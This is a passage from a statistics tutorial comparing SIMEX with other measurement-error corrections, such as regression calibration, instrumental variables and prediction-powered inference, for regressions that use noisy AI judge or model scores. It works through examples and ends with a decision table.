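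## Choosing between SIMEX and other corrections

In a linear regression, SIMEX approximates a correction that a researcher can calculate exactly from the same information. Whether to use SIMEX depends on the type of regression, what the researcher knows about the error, and whether there are any human labels.

### Dividing by the reliability

For a single noisy regressor with classical error, the exact correction is to divide the naive slope by the reliability, ρ. This needs no more information than SIMEX and fails under the same kinds of error.

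A matrix version handles several regressors. Suppose a researcher has a validation sample and regresses each true regressor on all the observed ones, putting the slopes from each regression in one row of a matrix, B. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome once we know the true regressors, the naive coefficients in a large sample are Bᵀβ, so

corrected coefficients = (Bᵀ)⁻¹ × naive coefficients.

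In the example with quality and response length, regressing true quality on the judge's rating and length gives slopes of 0.56 and 0.26. The corrected quality coefficient is 0.56/0.56 = 1, and the corrected length coefficient is 0.26 − 0.26 × 1 = 0. Quadratic SIMEX removes only part of each bias. Unlike standard SIMEX, the matrix also corrects for compressed scores and for errors that are correlated between regressors.

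*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) applies this formula to data that AI systems have extracted from medical records. The company that checked the extraction against human labels publishes B, and researchers can then correct their own regressions without seeing the labels. Precision and recall can't replace B, because two systems with the same precision and recall can have different matrices. Sondhi tested the method on Cox regression, a model of the time until an event, with 1,500 simulated patients and 300 more for validation. For a yes/no regressor with a true coefficient of 0.5, the correction reduced the bias from −0.256 to −0.015. Confidence intervals contained the true coefficients 94% to 99% of the time when they accounted for the uncertainty in B, and 82% to 92% of the time when they ignored it.

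The developer of a judge or probe could publish B in the same way, but B, like calibration, transfers only to similar data.

If a score is standardised, its slope has to be divided by √ρ instead of ρ. Jerzak and Jessee estimate ρ by splitting the questions behind a score into two halves and correlating the two half-scores. They divide each half-score's slope by the square root of that correlation, average the two results, and take the median over many splits.

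They also show that a popular alternative makes attenuation worse. Researchers who have a probability distribution for each person's true score sometimes draw scores from it, run the regression on each draw and average the coefficients. In the data on political knowledge and the duty to vote, this lowered the slope from 0.420 to 0.200, whereas the corrected estimates were above 0.6. The draws add noise, so the procedure amounts to SIMEX's simulation step without the extrapolation.

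### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each noisy score with the expected value of the true feature given that score. The steps are:

1. In a validation sample, regress X on W and all the controls.
2. Use the fitted equation to predict X for every item in the main data.
3. Run the regression of interest with the predictions in place of W.
4. Bootstrap all three steps together to get standard errors.

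Shaw and Shepherd note that step 1 also works with a second measurement in place of X, if its error is classical and independent of the error in W, so random mistakes in human labels do no harm. In a linear regression, the method gives the same result as the matrix correction, which is why it raised Nab and Groenwold's blood pressure coefficient more than quadratic SIMEX did.

Unlike SIMEX, regression calibration leaves a calibrated score unchanged, because the slope in step 1 is already 1. But it cannot handle differential error. It is also only approximate when the outcome is binary, because its predictions of X omit the part that W does not capture. In a linear regression, that part goes into the error term ε, but in a logistic or probit regression, it shrinks the estimated coefficient on X toward zero.

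The loss is small when effects are modest. In a probit regression with the running example's variances, normal distributions and a true coefficient of 1, regression calibration gives 0.87 in a large sample, quadratic SIMEX gives 0.82 and rational SIMEX gives 0.99. With a true coefficient of 2, they give 1.31, 1.32 and 1.83. So SIMEX can beat regression calibration when a yes/no outcome depends strongly on the feature, but only if the sample is large enough to fit the rational curve.

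### Instruments from repeated measures

Suppose two judges have rated the same responses, giving W₁ and W₂. The researcher can use W₂ as an instrument for W₁, which means estimating the slope as

Cov(W₂, Y)/Cov(W₂, W₁).

If the two errors are unrelated, the denominator is σ_X², with no error variance. If the error in W₂ is also unrelated to ε, the numerator is βσ_X², so the ratio is β. The method works without an estimate of σ_U², even if one judge is noisier than the other. If there are controls, the researcher regresses W₁ on W₂ and the controls, then uses the predictions in place of W₁ in the main regression.

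*When Predictions Become Regressors* points out that the error in W₁ is allowed to be related to the outcome, because only the instrument's error has to be unrelated to the outcome. An instrument can therefore help when one judge has rated both the attribute and the outcome. In the earlier example of a false effect, where β = 0 and the errors have a covariance of 0.2, SIMEX returned 0.20, while using an independent second judge's ratings as the instrument gives zero. Many researchers also swap the roles of the two measures and average the two estimates, which improves precision if both are valid. Here the swapped estimate is 0.20, so the average would include half of the false effect.

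*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applied instrumental variables to scores from two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 job tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated a fifth of them again. In a regression of wages on the resulting occupation scores, the coefficient was 0.080 with Haiku's scores alone and 0.100 with Sonnet's scores as the instrument. Espinal Maya concludes that the scores contain classical error and that the instrument corrected it.

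That conclusion assumes that the two models make independent errors, which is doubtful. On 114 tasks that GPT-4o-mini also rated, the Claude models' ratings correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.41 (Haiku) and 0.31 (Sonnet) with GPT-4o-mini's. If all three models' errors were independent, Haiku's reliability would be 0.77 × 0.41/0.31, or 1.02, and there would be nothing to correct. The sample is small, but shared errors are a more natural explanation for the high correlation between the Claude models. Espinal Maya recommends instruments from the same family because they correlate more strongly, but a high correlation helps only if it comes from the true feature. Shared error would make the correction too small.

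Other problems could make the coefficient too large. Both models were presumably trained on a lot of text about which jobs pay well, so their errors may be related to wages, although Espinal Maya argues against this because the prompt never mentions pay. The paper also recommends standardising scores, but instruments overcorrect standardised scores. If the occupation scores were standardised, the effect per standard deviation of the true feature would be nearer 0.09 than 0.10.

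*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado) proposes a way to get an instrument without a second judge. The researcher randomly splits the dataset in two, matches each text to the most similar text in the other half, and uses the match's score as the instrument. In simulations with a true coefficient of −2 and little noise, this method had a higher root mean squared error than the naive estimate with 5,000 texts (0.248 versus 0.177), but a lower one with 50,000 (0.087 versus 0.173).

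This method requires similar texts to have independent errors. When Canen and Enamorado added a shared disturbance to all the texts in a simulation, the error was 0.92, only slightly better than the naive estimate's 1.01. A judge that overrates long, confident answers will also overrate the most similar answer in the other half, so matching removes only the noise specific to one text. Rating the same text again with a different prompt removes that noise more directly.

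Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed a study of audience reactions to more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments. The study scored each speech by how closely its language was associated with women's topics. In the reanalysis, the score's coefficient for applause changed from −0.100 to −0.138, but its coefficient for any reaction changed only from −0.066 to −0.067. Noise in the score should have shrunk both original coefficients by roughly the same proportion, so noise alone probably does not explain the changes.

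Some methods take instruments from inside a single model. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* uses the trees of a random forest as instruments for one another, which requires their errors to be only weakly correlated. *EnsembleIV* (2023) transforms the candidate instruments so that the method still works when the errors are correlated. Both need some labelled items.

### Corrections anchored in human labels

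Prediction-powered inference combines model predictions for a whole dataset with human labels for a random part of it. Most work on it concerns predicted outcomes. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a version for predicted regressors called predict-then-debias. It requires three fits of the same regression:

corrected coefficient = naive coefficient in the unlabelled data + (coefficient with human labels − naive coefficient in the labelled data).

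The difference in brackets directly estimates the naive coefficient's bias. This requires no assumption about the source of the bias, so the method works for classical, Berkson and differential error. The labelled items have to be a random sample so that the bias is the same in the labelled and unlabelled data. If some items were more likely to be labelled than others, the researcher has to weight each labelled item by the inverse of its probability of selection. In the example of a false effect, the naive slope is 0.13 in both parts of the data and the slope from the human labels is zero, so the corrected slope is 0.13 + (0 − 0.13) = 0.

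Kluger and colleagues tested the method on house prices, using satellite predictions of night-time light and road density for 38,500 places and accurate measurements for another 1,500. Across 10,000 random samples, the naive coefficient on night-time light was consistently too high, while the corrected one was approximately unbiased. The corrected coefficient also varied less than one estimated from the 1,500 accurate measurements alone.

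A tuned version multiplies both naive coefficients by a factor estimated from the data. This factor approaches zero when the predictions are useless, so in large samples the method does no worse than using the labels alone.

The price of this robustness depends on the size of the effect. Suppose there are 200 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled responses in the running example, with an ε of variance 1. These are the approximate standard errors:

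| Method | True slope 1 | True slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Predict-then-debias, tuned | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| Regression calibration | 0.052 | 0.012 |

Predict-then-debias, the robust method, loses no precision relative to regression calibration when the true slope is 1, but it would need about 3,300 labels to match regression calibration's precision when the slope is zero. Researchers looking for small effects may therefore prefer regression calibration, provided they have checked that the error is not differential.

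Predict-then-debias also assumes the human labels are correct. If they contain random error with a variance of 0.25, its slope estimate converges to 0.8 instead of 1, because that is the slope a regression on the labels alone would give.

Design-based supervised learning is closely related. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compare it with prediction-powered inference when the outcome is a category that a language model has assigned. Both methods replace the outcome with

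g + (S/π)(Y − g),

where g is a prediction of the human label Y, S is 1 for labelled items and 0 for others, and π is the known probability that a human labels the item. This averages to Y over repeated samples, however poor g is. Prediction-powered inference uses the language model's output as g, whereas design-based supervised learning trains a small model on the human labels to predict Y from that output and the regressors. In a linear regression with a noisy regressor, a researcher can apply the same adjustment to X² and XY, the products from which least squares calculates the slope.

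On 2,974 online comments with 300 human labels, the human labels alone gave a root mean squared error of 5.23 percentage points. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Luna reduced it to 4.81, but untuned prediction-powered inference raised it to 5.78. The uncorrected regression had an error of 4.62, lower than both, because its bias contributed less error than the randomness that either correction added. With more labels, the corrections would have the lower error, since labels reduce their randomness but not the uncorrected regression's bias. Wang and Li found that keeping the language model's probabilities, instead of only its top category, lowered the error of both corrections in every comparison.

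Labels can also be used inefficiently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with the formula that corrects a judge's average verdict using its sensitivity and specificity. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, treating a random 10% of the human votes as known. The 90% confidence intervals had these average widths:

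| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.27–0.30 |

The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was as low as 0.14 for these judges, so it multiplied sampling errors by up to seven. Fitting the same misclassification model by maximum likelihood gave intervals as narrow as the tuned method's, so the problem was the formula rather than the model. The formula uses the labels only to estimate error rates, even though they also contain direct information about the win rate. The exact corrections for yes/no regressors have the same weakness.

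Even the best of these results is disappointing, because the 41 to 49 human votes per comparison would alone give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. A weak judge adds little to a small set of labels, whichever correction is used.

Shaw and Shepherd recommend generalized raking when many variables contain errors. It fits the regression to the labelled items only and weights them so that certain totals match those of the full dataset. In synthetic data modelled on the records of 10,335 mothers and children, with 996 validated cases, raking cut some standard errors by up to half compared with simple weighting.

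### What each method returns under different errors

The next table compares the methods in large samples, with σ_X² = 1. SIMEX and the instrument use two ratings from the same judge, while regression calibration and predict-then-debias use human labels. The SIMEX column assumes the exact curve.

| Type of error | True slope | Naive | SIMEX | Instrument | Regression calibration | Predict-then-debias |
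|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibrated score | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% of the error shared by both ratings | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Related to the outcome | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Classical, with noisy human labels | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

SIMEX and the instrument agree in every row because both use the same replicates. If they disagree in a real linear regression, the likely causes are the extrapolant, a mistake in σ_U² or sampling error. Their agreement is not evidence that the error is classical.

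### When SIMEX is the better choice

SIMEX needs only the measurement-error variance σ_U² and a program that fits the regression. Predict-then-debias is equally flexible but requires labels from the researcher's own data, so SIMEX's flexibility matters most when those labels are unavailable.

SIMEX is also useful when the score is transformed before the regression. Suppose an outcome depends on whether the true feature exceeds 1.5, as it does for 6.7% of items if X is normal. In the running example, 11% of the noisy ratings exceed this threshold, but only 3.3% of the predictions from regression calibration do. With SIMEX, a researcher can add the noise before applying the threshold, as in the method for categorised scores.

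The simulation is useful even if you don't trust the extrapolation. In the example with quality and length, doubling the error variance lowers the quality coefficient from 0.56 to 0.39 and raises the length coefficient from 0.26 to 0.37. In a linear regression with one noisy input and classical error, removing noise always moves the coefficients further than adding the same amount does, and in the opposite direction. The change of 0.10 in the length coefficient is therefore a lower bound on its bias, which is actually 0.26. The bound holds as long as the added variance is no larger than the true error variance, so a guess at σ_U² that errs on the low side is enough. The bound is not guaranteed with several noisy inputs.

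Someone with no information about the error can calculate how large σ_U² would have to be to change the conclusion. The length coefficient of 0.26 would fall to zero if the judge's reliability were 0.67. A reader who is confident that the judge's reliability is above 0.67 and that its errors are classical can conclude that the reward model favours length.

### Decision table

The recommendations below are for continuous scores. For yes/no features, MC-SIMEX takes the place of SIMEX.

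| What the researcher has | Recommended method | What it requires | When to use SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate human labels for a random sample of the main data | Tuned predict-then-debias, or design-based supervised learning if the outcome is the predicted variable | Usually a few hundred labels, and more for small effects | As a check on sensitivity to noise |
| Human labels with random mistakes | Regression calibration | Error unrelated to the outcome | Yes/no outcomes with strong effects, or scores with a threshold |
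| Human labels from another dataset | Rescale the scores, then apply the exact correction | The same compression and error variance in both datasets, and error unrelated to the outcome | Any model without an exact formula |
| Independent replicates, no labels | Linear regression: an instrument or the exact correction | Independent errors, unrelated to the outcome; no compression; reliability clearly above zero | Nonlinear models, with both quadratic and rational curves |
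| Only a reported reliability | Linear regression: the exact correction, over a range of reliabilities | A reliability from similar data that counts the same things as error | Nonlinear models, over the same range |
| Nothing | Report the naive coefficient and the error variance that would overturn the conclusion | Classical error, even for this limited claim | To show how added noise moves each coefficient |
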